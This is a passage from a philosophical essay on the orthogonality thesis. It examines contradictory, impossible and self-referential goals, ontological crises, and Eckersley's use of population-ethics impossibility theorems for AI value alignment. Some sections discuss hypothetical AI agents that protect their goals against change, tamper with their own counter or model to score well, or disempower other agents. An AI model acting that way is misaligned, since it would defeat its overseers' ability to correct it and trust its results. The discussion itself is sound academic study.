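Williams then points out that when I discover that two of my beliefs can't both be true, I tend to lose confidence in at least one of them, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. But when I discover that I can't have both of two things I want, I may want each of them as much as before. I may also go on regretting the one I give up, whereas I no longer hold a belief once I decide it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* adds that in another paper he held that rationality requires us to see conflicts of belief as ultimately eliminable, but doesn't require us to see ethical conflicts that way.

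This difference supports the orthogonality thesis. A more intelligent agent will notice more of the conflicts among its beliefs and among its wants. It will then be under pressure to change its beliefs but, if Williams is right, under no similar pressure to change its wants. An agent could therefore get much smarter and still have conflicting wants.

Sometimes logic does seem to be the obstacle. Williams imagines an Australian who is torn between a Christmassy Christmas in Austria and the familiar heat of Christmas at home. No obvious change in the facts would let him have both. But unlike the person with the apples, he has two separate wants. He could satisfy either one, and he has to choose between them.

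To turn his two wants into one impossible want, we would need a principle that anyone who wants A and wants B also wants A-and-B. Philosophers call the equivalent principle for obligations "agglomeration", and Williams rejects it. Suppose Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym at seven. Williams would say that she ought to keep each promise, but he would deny that she ought to keep both, because she can't.

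Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, argues that Williams goes too far in refusing to combine obligations. If the law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to do some other service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight, then he clearly ought to do the other service. We can't derive this without combining his two obligations, so Beirlaen proposes combining obligations only when the person can meet them together.

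A looser version of this rule works for wants. We can combine two wants as long as some possible world satisfies both. The lazy man then wants a drink in his chair, even if nobody will bring him one. But someone who wants an even number of apples for one reason and an odd number for another doesn't therefore want a number that is both even and odd.

Conflicting wants may even be appropriate. Feldman and Hazlett's *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* discusses someone who wants to eat an éclair because it is delicious and also wants not to eat it because it is unhealthy. They think both desires fit the facts, because one thing can be good in one way and bad in another, whereas nothing is both true and false. They defend the same view about having a child, and think someone who had no desire for one of the options would be missing something. But they don't think eating the éclair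 could be both the best option and not the best.

*A Puzzle About Desire* makes a similar distinction. The claim that a rational person never desires both P and not-P is plausible, but only if "desire" means wanting something wholeheartedly, after considering everything relevant. The paper also explores the idea that to desire P is to prefer how things would be if P were true to how they would be if P were false. On this account, a person who wholeheartedly wanted both to eat the éclair and not to eat it would prefer eating it to not eating it and also prefer not eating it to eating it, which no utility function allows. We can't make this comparison for someone who wants the number of apples to be both even and odd, because there is no way things would be if it were both.

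### Searching for the largest prime

The contradiction in the apples example is easy to spot, but others are well hidden. Suppose an agent wants to write down the largest prime number. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. There is no largest prime, but this isn't obvious, because primes get rarer as numbers get larger and might seem to run out.

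Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. No finite list of primes is complete, so there is no largest prime.

There is no largest prime, so the agent's goal was impossible all along. If it gets 1 point for writing down the largest prime and 0 otherwise, every outcome scores 0 and its utility function is constant, like the one for the apples. Yet before it learns the proof, it might spend years searching and building faster computers.

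Ordinary probability theory can't describe this agent, because the theory requires giving every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that obeyed this rule would be certain of Euclid's theorem, that there are infinitely many primes, without having seen a proof. Theories of logical uncertainty drop the requirement, so the agent can treat worlds with finitely many primes as possible, although they aren't, and give them less and less weight as it reasons. In one such theory, logical induction, the agent's probabilities behave like prices in a betting market, approaching 1 for every statement it could prove and 0 for every statement it could disprove. According to Arbital, by early 2017 researchers had specified logically uncertain agents that keep their goals when they rewrite themselves. The computing time these agents needed grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential of the size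 of the statements they considered.

The agent searches because searching has a higher expected utility than doing nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a largest prime exists, and a 1 percent chance that a year of searching would find it if it does. The search then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

Once the agent understands Euclid's proof, the first of these numbers falls sharply, but it may not reach zero. Suppose the agent allows a one-in-a-billion chance that it has misunderstood the proof. Searching then has an expected utility of 0.00000000001, still above 0. If the agent cares about nothing else, it should keep searching, or at least keep checking the proof. If it also cares even slightly about paperclips, it will almost certainly make paperclips instead. The proof therefore ends the search if the agent becomes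 completely certain or has something else worth doing.

An agent that wants to find the largest prime for its own sake will stop searching once it learns Euclid's proof that there isn't one. Greater intelligence ends the pursuit here, but this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis. His test is to suppose that aliens offered a mathematician a fortune for the largest prime. She would stop at the same point and for the same reason, so wanting the prime for its own sake makes the search no harder than searching for pay.

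To keep an otherwise capable prime-seeker searching confidently, we would have to stop it from learning some elementary mathematics, which would make it worse at other things too. It would resemble an agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that such minds may be possible but might well be weak or defective in other ways. The prime-seeker's handicap would come from a false belief rather than an unusual goal.

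It is less clear whether the agent still wants the largest prime once it has stopped looking. Hume thought that his longing for a fruit he expected to taste excellent would cease if someone convinced him that it didn't. But the agent has learned only that the largest prime doesn't exist, not that it lacks the quality that made it desirable, and Williams's remarks about regret suggest that a desire can outlast the hope of satisfying it. The utility function can't settle this, because it is constant whether the agent still longs for the largest prime or has forgotten about it.

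People have long pursued goals like this. Ancient Greek geometers tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. Excluding contradictory goals from the orthogonality thesis would be difficult in practice because there is no general method for finding them. Some goals amount to finding a number with a certain property, and no computer program can determine in every such case whether the number exists.

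### Maximizing phlogiston

Some goals are consistent but can't be achieved, because they are about something that doesn't exist. One of the agents on Geraschenko's 2016 list maximized phlogiston, a substance early chemists used to explain burning. If only one of this agent and a paperclip maximizer was possible, he wanted to know why. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the two cases differed, and referred him to a discussion of an AI that could only consider classical theories of atoms.

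We can describe a world that contains phlogiston without contradicting ourselves. A utility function that counts kilograms of phlogiston is therefore not constant, because it scores that world higher than ours. But it gives 0 to every world that obeys the known laws of chemistry. An agent that starts out believing in phlogiston can compare its options. Once it learns modern chemistry, it becomes nearly indifferent among them, because it sees only a small chance that the chemists are wrong.

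Hume thought we could loosely call a passion unreasonable if it was founded on "the supposition of the existence of objects, which really do not exist". Strictly, he thought the mistake is in the judgment, and the passion gives way once we notice the mistake. A phlogiston maximizer that worked as Hume describes would drop its goal once it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

An agent whose goal contradicts itself might instead reinterpret the goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, its model of what the world contains, but has a goal that refers to the old one. In his example, an agent is supposed to keep part of a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, so it has to translate its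 utility function before it can make plans.

De Blanc's method matches each state in the new model with one or more states in the old model, and assigns the new state the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by how well they match. To find the matches, it searches for the pair of translations, one from new states to old and one from old to new, with which each model best simulates the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

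He tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The translated utility function gives 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which is surely what the agent's designers would have wanted.

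The corridor is an easy case because its right-hand end still exists. It is much less obvious how an agent should reinterpret a goal about phlogiston. Chemists used to think that charcoal was rich in phlogiston because it burns almost completely, and some later identified phlogiston with hydrogen. The agent could therefore stockpile charcoal or produce hydrogen. De Blanc's method might favor one of these, but he calls it ad hoc, and it only works for small models of a particular type. Even if the two theories' predictions matched perfectly, the agent might not end up with the goal its designers intended.

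The same problem can arise for a paperclip maximizer. Geraschenko wondered whether one might change what it counts as a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. If it did, learning more physics would have changed what it was trying to make. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible agent keeps making ordinary paperclips, however much physics it knows. But the possibility makes it harder to predict what an agent with a given goal will do once it knows much more than its designers did.

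### Moral principles that can't all be true

The contradictions so far concerned what the world would have to be like. A moral goal can also contain a contradiction about which worlds are better than others. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to argue that this matters for AI. One of them concerns four principles that many people find attractive. Other things being equal:

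- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone in a population better off, and adding more people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger group of worse-off people such that giving everyone in both groups the same welfare, even if it is only just above the lower level, would be at least as good.
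- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Each principle seems reasonable on its own, but no ranking satisfies all four. To see why, suppose we measure welfare in points, that 100 is very high and that 1, 2 and 3 are barely above zero. Suppose also that a million people at 100 would be good enough for the quality principle. We can then compare four worlds:

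| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| W | a million people at 100 |
| X | the same million at 101, and a much larger group at 1 |
| Y | as many people as in X, all at 2 |
| Z | as many people as in X, all at 3 |

Dominance addition implies that X is at least as good as W. Inequality aversion implies that Y is at least as good as X if the larger group is large enough. Egalitarian dominance implies that Z is better than Y. Together, these imply that Z is better than W. But the quality principle implies that W is at least as good as Z.

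All four worlds are possible, unlike a table with both an even and an odd number of apples, but no ranking of them obeys all four principles. An agent that tried to follow the principles in each choice between two worlds could end up with circular preferences. So in this case, a contradiction in the content of a goal does produce incoherent preferences.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate doctors' time or which targets to choose in war, shouldn't have utility functions or any other complete ranking of outcomes. Any complete ranking has to violate at least one of the principles, and he doubts that anyone is entitled to decide which.

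Eckersley argues that the paradoxes matter now, even if today's systems only make small decisions, because bureaucracies already face the same tensions and a chain of small decisions can add up to a large one. Having a machine learn its values from people, instead of having designers write them down, doesn't avoid the conflict either. When people compare outcomes two at a time, their choices will reflect the same conflicting principles. If the machine turns these choices into a complete ranking, it has to violate one of the principles somewhere.

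We might instead look for a compromise, for example between total and average welfare. Eckersley objects that an exchange rate that seems sensible now could become absurd later. Suppose we score a world by adding its average welfare to one eight-billionth of its total welfare. With 8 billion people, the two parts count equally. With 8 trillion people, the second part is a thousand times as large as the first, so the average hardly matters.

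The simplest reply is to give up one of the principles. Suppose the larger group in X has 99 million people. Adding up everyone's welfare gives W 100 million points, X and Y 200 million each, and Z 300 million. This ranking isn't circular, and it keeps every principle except quality. It implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of very happy people, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends accepting it. Eckersley thinks building this answer into a machine would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which principle to give up.

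He may be right, but that is a point about which machines people should build. A machine that adds up welfare is clearly possible, and so is one that keeps the quality principle and gives up dominance addition. The theorem rules out only an agent whose ranking follows all four principles.

Eckersley's own solution is to make the machine's objective uncertain, for example by leaving some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that one gap is never enough to resolve a circle like this. If the machine ranks X at least as high as W, Y at least as high as X, and Z above Y, then transitivity already forces it to rank Z above W. It therefore has to leave at least two of the four comparisons open. For example, it could rank X, Y and Z among themselves but leave W unranked against all of them. If it then has to choose between W and Z, Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask a human, pick at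 random or look for a better option, and he admits that none of these is ideal.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that one world is better than another. These probabilities describe the machine's uncertainty about which complete ranking is correct. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the chances of violating each principle must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one of them must be 25 percent or more. In general, for a circle of n comparisons, at least one chance of violation must be 1/n or more.

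Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines would be safer if they were uncertain about their objectives. He expects an agent that is certain of an open-ended objective to disempower other agents in almost all cases, and an uncertain agent to do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and it isn't obvious, because power may help with all of the goals an uncertain agent is considering.

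Uncertainty doesn't make the original circle go away either. Suppose the machine divides its confidence equally among four rankings, each of which violates a different one of the principles:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Principle it violates |
|---|---|
| Z, Y, X, W | quality |
| W, Z, Y, X | dominance addition |
| X, W, Z, Y | inequality aversion |
| Y, X, W, Z | egalitarian dominance |

This achieves the lowest possible limit of 25 percent for every principle. But three of the four rankings put X above W, three put Y above X, three put Z above Y, and three put W above Z. If the machine always chose whichever of two worlds was more likely to be better, it would have circular preferences again. If it considered all four worlds together, each would have a 25 percent chance of being the best. Under one of Eckersley's proposed rules, the machine would ask for supervision in a case like this,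 but the supervisor would have to choose among the same four worlds.

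## What about goals that refer to the agent's own mind?

An agent can have goals about its own mind, such as becoming stupid or having circular preferences. Most of these goals pass the coherence test easily, although they sound contradictory. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually set them aside with little discussion.

### Wanting to be stupid

A simple utility function for the desire to be stupid could assign 1 to any outcome in which the agent is stupid by tomorrow and 0 to any other. Each outcome gets one number, so the axioms hold, just as they do for the goal of making paperclips. The agent isn't stupid yet, but that doesn't make its goal incoherent, any more than being sober makes it incoherent to want to be drunk.

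How long the agent stays intelligent depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants to be stupid by tomorrow, it will presumably damage itself tonight. But it might instead want to be stupid for as many years as possible. A stupid machine can't repair itself or defend its power supply, so if it damaged itself tonight, it might last ten years. If it first spent a century building guards and repair robots, it might last a million years, so it would have a good reason to be extremely intelligent for that century.

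In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two forms of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong form, more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal are compatible in any given environment. In the weak form, they are compatible in at least one environment. (Yudkowsky uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction.) Miller et al. count the desire to be stupid as an exception to both forms, but it seems to be an exception only to the strong one. Bostrom raises this desire as a problem only for minds that can modify themselves, and a machine that can't access its own hardware will stay intelligent even if it wants to be stupid. It might be hard to keep a superintelligence from its hardware for long, but the weak form doesn't require this to be easy.

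### Wanting circular preferences

A coherent agent can also want to be incoherent. Suppose an agent has no preferences among fruit, and its only aim is to come to prefer apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. It assigns utility 1 to outcomes in which it gets these preferences and 0 to the rest. Its present preferences satisfy the axioms, because wanting to have circular preferences is different from having them. Bostrom gives a more appealing example with the same structure, an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that acts from compassion.

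Once the fruit agent finds a way to rewrite itself, it will do so, and its preferences will then violate transitivity, provided we count an apple as the same option whatever the agent turned down for it. The agent can foresee that traders will exploit it, so before rewriting itself it might give its money to a trustee with orders to refuse all swaps of fruit. A coherence requirement that applies only to present preferences would exclude this agent only after it rewrites itself.

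The usual argument that agents protect their goals gives the opposite result here. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now, so a paperclip maximizer will normally keep its own. The fruit agent reasons the same way, but its goal is to have circular preferences, and it will never have them if it stays as it is.

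### What defenders exclude

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong excludes all goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. He grants that an agent that wanted to be less efficient could start at any level of intelligence. He excludes this goal because the agent wouldn't stay at that level long, and because it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place.

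The paper suggests an answer to the second worry. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal must claim that a highly motivated society couldn't design an efficient agent with that goal, even with a million years and huge resources. He supplies the motivation by imagining a truthful and powerful being that will reward the society if it succeeds, destroy it if it fails, and never run the design. A society in that position could surely design a brilliant machine that wanted to be stupid, so the only remaining worry is that the machine wouldn't stay brilliant.

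Another of Armstrong's examples is harder to classify. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent and rich enough set of rules for proving things about arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A being that reasons by such rules therefore has a "Gödel statement" that it can't prove. Armstrong's agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. It can't do so now, assuming that its smarter self could prove everything the agent can. If it becomes that smarter self, its goal then refers to a being that is smarter still, and the same problem recurs. If the goal instead referred to one fixed smarter being, the agent could succeed by becoming smarter than that being.

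Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. This makes the boundary hard to draw, because an agent that wants to do what Alice asks doesn't have a goal about its own intelligence, but Alice might ask it to become less capable. A friendly agent might be in this position, since people could have good reasons to ask a very capable machine to limit itself. Such an agent presumably still falls within the thesis, because its goal doesn't "intrinsically" refer to its intelligence; only Alice's particular request does.

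Armstrong's exclusion is not a coherence condition. It rules out being stupid, a goal with a well-defined utility function, but in a footnote he keeps logically impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens (the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q").

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, get a similar exclusion from Bostrom's wording. They assume that the phrase "more or less" is meant to allow for "paradoxes like goals that imply reducing intelligence", and not for ethical limits. That is a reasonable reading of Bostrom, but a goal of reducing one's own intelligence is not a paradox, because an agent could achieve it.

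Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, takes self-reference more seriously. The framework combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. Häggström tests it against four challenges: self-referential contradictions, an argument from physics by Max Tegmark, moral realism, and the messiness of human motivation. He concludes that the criticisms are "far from conclusive" but that the framework's scope needs more work. He also seems to regard self-reference and incoherence as different problems, since the podcast episode *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019) discusses them one after the other. The desire to be stupid supports this distinction because it refers to the agent without being incoherent, although some goals have both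 features.

### Wanting this very desire to fail

Suppose an agent wants this very desire to go unsatisfied. A utility function for it would give 1 to worlds where the desire is satisfied and 0 to worlds where it isn't, but neither score is right for any world. If a world gets 1, the desire is satisfied there, which means that it goes unsatisfied, so the world should have got 0. If a world gets 0, the desire is unsatisfied there, which is what the agent wanted, so the world should have got 1.

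The goal of making the number of apples both even and odd yields a constant utility function, which ranks all the agent's options as tied. The self-defeating desire doesn't provide even that ranking.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers the simplest response, that nobody can have such a desire. On one account, having a desire means being disposed to do whatever you believe would bring about one of the worlds you want. A desire therefore has to divide the possible worlds into wanted and unwanted ones, and this one can't. Anyone who insisted that they had it, perhaps because they paid a hypnotist to implant it, would be mistaken.

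That account doesn't suit philosophers who think that a desire is a relation to something like a sentence in the mind. Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, argues that they have no good reason to say that we can believe certain sentences but never desire them. A programmer could store the sentence "this goal is not achieved" in the part of a machine that holds its goals. But the machine's behaviour would depend on how the rest of the program handled a sentence it couldn't score, so we couldn't tell from the sentence alone what the machine was trying to do.

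Skow's main concern is a less artificial desire, the desire to be badly off. This desire is paradoxical if your well-being depends on how far your desires are satisfied. Suppose your other desires put your well-being at −6, and you want, with a strength of 10, for it to be below zero. If this desire is satisfied, your well-being rises by 10 points to 4, so you aren't badly off and the desire isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, your well-being falls by 10 points to −16, so you are badly off and the desire is satisfied. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure sees no problem here, because a person can want to be in pain without contradiction. Whether a goal is paradoxical can therefore depend on what we take its words to mean.

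Skow solves this by letting desires be satisfied to a degree, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Suppose well-being can range from −90 to 90, and the desire to be badly off goes steadily from fully satisfied at −90 to fully frustrated at 90. At a well-being of −5.4, the desire is satisfied to degree 5.4/90 = 0.06. This adds 0.6 points to the original −6 and gives −5.4, so the result is consistent with the level we assumed. The person is badly off, and partly satisfying this desire has made them slightly better off.

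We can apply the same idea to an agent whose only desire is that none of its desires be satisfied. Skow argues that this desire is satisfied to degree zero, the only value that equals its own negative. If that holds in every world, the agent has a constant utility function, and its goal is no more of a problem than the apples example. But this works only if the desire can be satisfied by degrees. Skow concedes that his theory still rules out desires with a sharp cut-off, such as one that is completely satisfied whenever well-being is below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise.

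### Mal and Ben

Two goals can also be paradoxical together even if neither is paradoxical alone. In Jerzak's example, Mal's strongest desire is that Ben not get what he most wants, while Ben's strongest desire is that Mal get what she most wants. If Mal gets her wish, Ben doesn't get his, but his wish was for Mal to get hers, so she doesn't. If she doesn't get her wish, Ben gets his, so she does get hers.

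It is much harder to deny that Mal can want Ben not to get what he wants. She may swat away whatever he reaches for and destroy his job applications. If he wants ice cream, she keeps it from him, and if he started wanting macaroons, she would keep those from him instead. The best explanation is that she has this desire. Suppose that Ben, who has been hoping that his friend Monika gets a job, forgets about her and starts wanting Mal to get what she wants. Anyone who says the two desires can't exist together has to say that Mal has lost hers, though nothing in her has changed, or that Ben has failed to form his. Jerzak finds both implausible and prefers to change the logic, so that it is indeterminate whether either of them gets their wish.

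This answer doesn't supply a utility function, because an agent that has to choose needs a number even for the indeterminate worlds. A designer could give every such world a score of 0. The resulting machine would frustrate Ben whenever he wanted ice cream or a job for Monika, and would count his good wishes as a failure. Its utility function would be coherent and would match Mal's desire in every world where that desire is either definitely satisfied or definitely not. So even if Mal's exact goal can't be turned into a utility function, an agent very much like her is possible.

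### Goals about reasons and methods

Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is easiest to apply to goals that concern only results. One of his harder cases on Arbital is the goal of making paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips. A terminal reason is something the agent cares about for its own sake.

A factory worker who makes paperclips for money, and cares about money for its own sake, fits this description. But the worker's final goal is to have money rather than to fit the description. An agent whose final goal was to fit the description would have to make sure it had a suitable motive. It might rewrite itself to love the sound of bending wire, and then bend wire into paperclips.

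This goal is coherent if outcomes include the agent's motives. We can assign 1 to outcomes in which the agent makes paperclips from a suitable motive and 0 to all others. "Never lie" similarly required outcomes to include whether the agent had lied. But planning factories isn't enough to achieve this goal. The agent may also have to change what it cares about, and it might then lose interest in its original goal.

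Goals that dictate a method are similar. An agent might want to win at chess while choosing every move at random. A brilliant agent could have this goal, but it would have to leave its intelligence unused during the game. Miller and colleagues recognize a case like this when they say that almost any agent would benefit from becoming more rational, unless its final goal involves being irrational. Such an agent is possible, but it may not stay rational if it can rewrite itself.

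### Does every powerful agent refer to itself?

There is an argument that Armstrong's exception covers almost every agent worth worrying about, rather than only a few with odd goals. An agent that wants to change the physical world needs a model of that world. A powerful agent is an important part of the world, so its model has to include the agent itself. If the exception applies to any goal that involves any part of the agent's own machinery, it covers every such agent, and the orthogonality thesis holds in full only for agents confined to something like a game of chess.

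The argument also limits what these agents can value. Suppose a machine has a model that predicts what will happen, a search procedure that looks for plans, and a value function that scores the predicted results. The easiest way to get a high score might be to corrupt the model so that it predicts wonderful results. The machine would then have little effect on the world. To prevent this, its values would have to include keeping the model intact.

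The first part of the argument confuses what an agent believes with what it wants. Some of a paperclip maximizer's beliefs have to be about itself, but its utility function can still depend only on the number of paperclips. It wants an accurate model because accurate predictions help it make paperclips. Accuracy is therefore an instrumental goal, and the orthogonality thesis is about final goals.

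The danger of a corrupted model depends on what the value function scores. If it scores the number of paperclips shown on the machine's counter, a machine that tampers with the counter does very well at its goal, but the goal was badly chosen. If it scores actual paperclips, the machine will use its current model to evaluate any plan to corrupt that model. The current model will predict that the plan produces few paperclips, so the machine will reject it. This argument assumes that the machine starts with a decent model and that its designers can specify actual paperclips, which may be very hard. But the thesis claims only that such an agent is possible, not that it is easy to build.

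Another reply is that an agent whose goal refers to itself could build a separate optimizer to pursue the goal. The optimizer would also be part of the world, so it would have to represent itself. If its task was to do what the first agent would want, it might also have to represent that agent's thoughts about the optimizer. These loops make such optimizers hard to design, and nobody has a complete theory of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. But the loops don't limit how intelligent the optimizer could be or what it could value.

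The second reply also shows how little Armstrong's proviso removes. An agent that wants to be stupid has a goal about itself, but another machine could aim to make that agent stupid and keep it that way, and would have no reason to become stupid itself. Arbitrarily intelligent agents can therefore still aim at the state of the world that the first agent wants, as long as the goal is about some other agent. Even the self-defeating desire has such a counterpart. Mal wants another person's desire to fail, which causes no problem until that person forms a desire about Mal's.

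### Existing and lasting

The coherence requirement excludes only the paradoxical goals in this section. The desire that this very desire not be satisfied has no utility function unless it can be satisfied to a degree, and Mal's desire has none in worlds where Ben wishes her well. The first desire might still be excluded without the requirement, since it is unclear what an agent would have to do to count as having it. The desires to be stupid, to have circular preferences, and to act from a particular motive or by a particular method are all coherent. A defender who wants to exclude any of them needs a different condition, such as that the agent must be able to keep both its goal and its intelligence.

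Häggström's 2021 paper, drawing on comments from Armstrong, suggests thinking about such a condition by picturing an agent's final goal as a point that may move through the space of possible goals and perhaps settle somewhere. On this picture, the orthogonality thesis suggests that a goal could settle at most of the points in the space. The fruit agent's original goal isn't one of them, because the agent achieves it by changing its own preferences. The agent that wants to be stupid might keep its goal to the end and lose only its intelligence.

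This thesis is stronger than the one Bostrom and Armstrong defend. Armstrong says he is trying to show only that agents with the various combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not that the two can vary freely over time. His claim would hold even if each agent existed only for a moment.

The stronger thesis also threatens goals that have nothing to do with the agent's mind. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its source code. The captor orders the maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer gives up its goal. Häggström notes that this might not work on an agent whose decision theory is designed to resist blackmail.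 According to Miller and colleagues, a rational agent should change its utility function exactly when it expects the change to produce a better outcome by its current one. Whether an agent is ever in that position depends partly on the other agents around it.

A defender who excludes the desire to be stupid because it wouldn't last must specify how long a goal has to last and in what surroundings. An agent that wanted to be stupid from 2200 could stay brilliant until then, and the paperclip maximizer might give up its goal the first time it met something stronger.

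## If circular preferences are excluded, what else might be?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have a good reason to exclude circular preferences, since an agent with them can't be very good at getting what it wants. But by excluding them for this reason, defenders concede that intelligence puts at least one limit on what an agent can prefer. If there is one limit, there may be others, and some might matter more.

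### Geraschenko's worry

Geraschenko mentioned circular preferences only as an example when he raised this worry. It is a powerful example because people had to discover the limit. Someone who had never heard of a money pump could easily have put an agent with circular preferences on a list of possible superintelligences, and we may be making similar mistakes now. Geraschenko thought an agent that understood "things like symmetry" would very likely face further restrictions, though he didn't say which goals they would exclude.

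Defining the space of goals as whatever goals intelligent agents can have would make the thesis true by definition, and it is easy to do this by accident. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see past its narrow outlook, recognize that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. If defenders always reply like this, nothing a machine does could count against the thesis. Häggström concedes that his answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

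Yudkowsky's version on Arbital avoids the problem by defining the relevant goals as those that someone could competently pursue for pay, without asking what agents can want. He also describes a case that he accepts would contradict the thesis. Suppose it is easy to work out how to make paperclips, but peculiarly hard for an agent to make sure that it goes on wanting them, and suppose the same difficulty arises for every goal except being nice to all sapient life. The thesis in this form is therefore not a tautology and could turn out to be false, as Geraschenko suspected.

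The four axioms don't mention any particular outcome. Suppose a friendly agent assigns utility 1 to a world of flourishing people, 0.1 to a world full of paperclips, and 0 to an empty world. If we swap the first two numbers, we get an agent that wants paperclips most, and its preferences are as coherent as before. The same is true for any other requirement that concerns only the pattern of an agent's preferences. Such a requirement can exclude circular preferences, because they remain circular when we swap the outcomes, but it can't exclude this paperclip maximizer without excluding the friendly agent too.

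A restriction that favoured some goals over others would therefore need another source. It could come from a richer idea of rationality, on which some things are worth wanting and others aren't, or from facts about how minds work, if some goals are harder to keep than others.

### Which arguments support circular preferences too?

Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that there were six arguments for orthogonality, each stronger than the last, and that only the crude early ones would equally support circular preferences. The crudest is the argument from the number of possible minds, which he had already conceded. In his Arbital article, he tests several of the arguments in a similar way, by asking whether they would also show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

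One early argument derives from Hume. When a mind judges that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, something in the mind causes that judgement, and different causes could produce the opposite judgement in another mind. Yudkowsky admits that the same argument would equally show that a mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5. It would also show that a mind could have circular preferences, since each of the three comparisons could have its own cause.

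He thinks a more careful version of the argument does better. Preferences aren't properties of the material world, so we can vary what a mind prefers without affecting its predictions about quarks. This argument doesn't extend to minds that get arithmetic wrong, but it still seems to support circular preferences, because an agent with circular preferences over fruit could be an excellent physicist. Its problem is acting on what it knows. So even the careful version shows only that strange preferences are compatible with good predictions, while the thesis requires that they also be compatible with skill at getting results.

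The argument from reflective stability doesn't extend to circular preferences, but Geraschenko's objection to that argument still stands: an agent that wants to keep a goal won't necessarily become powerful while keeping it.

The last argument appeals to explicit designs. Theorists have written down formulas for idealized agents that calculate the expected utility of every available policy and choose the one with the highest. Each formula takes a utility function as input, and any utility function will do, whether it values paperclips or human welfare. Circular preferences are excluded because no utility function can represent them. These agents are counterexamples to the claim that all possible minds must end up valuing the same things.

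Geraschenko replied that they aren't agents we ought to care about. The simplest of them are larger than their own environments and cannot modify themselves. Theorists have since designed agents that can reflect on and rewrite themselves, but these are still far too slow to be practical. Yudkowsky responds on Arbital that anyone who rejects the thesis must now claim something specific, for example that these designs can be made efficient when the goal is to protect sapient life but not when it is to make paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect that difference.

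This is a good reply to people who think every intelligent machine would become kind, but only a partial answer to Geraschenko. It shows that circular preferences are a poor precedent, because they fail for a reason that can't apply to any goal with a utility function. But it doesn't show that every utility function still works when the agent has to be small and fast. Geraschenko was predicting theorems that nobody has proved, so the lack of a known obstacle can't settle whether the prediction is right.

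### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith once hoped that coherence would exclude much more than circular preferences. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he argued that we can be fairly confident that fully rational creatures would converge in what they desire. If that were true, and if great intelligence brought full rationality, very little of the orthogonality thesis would be left.

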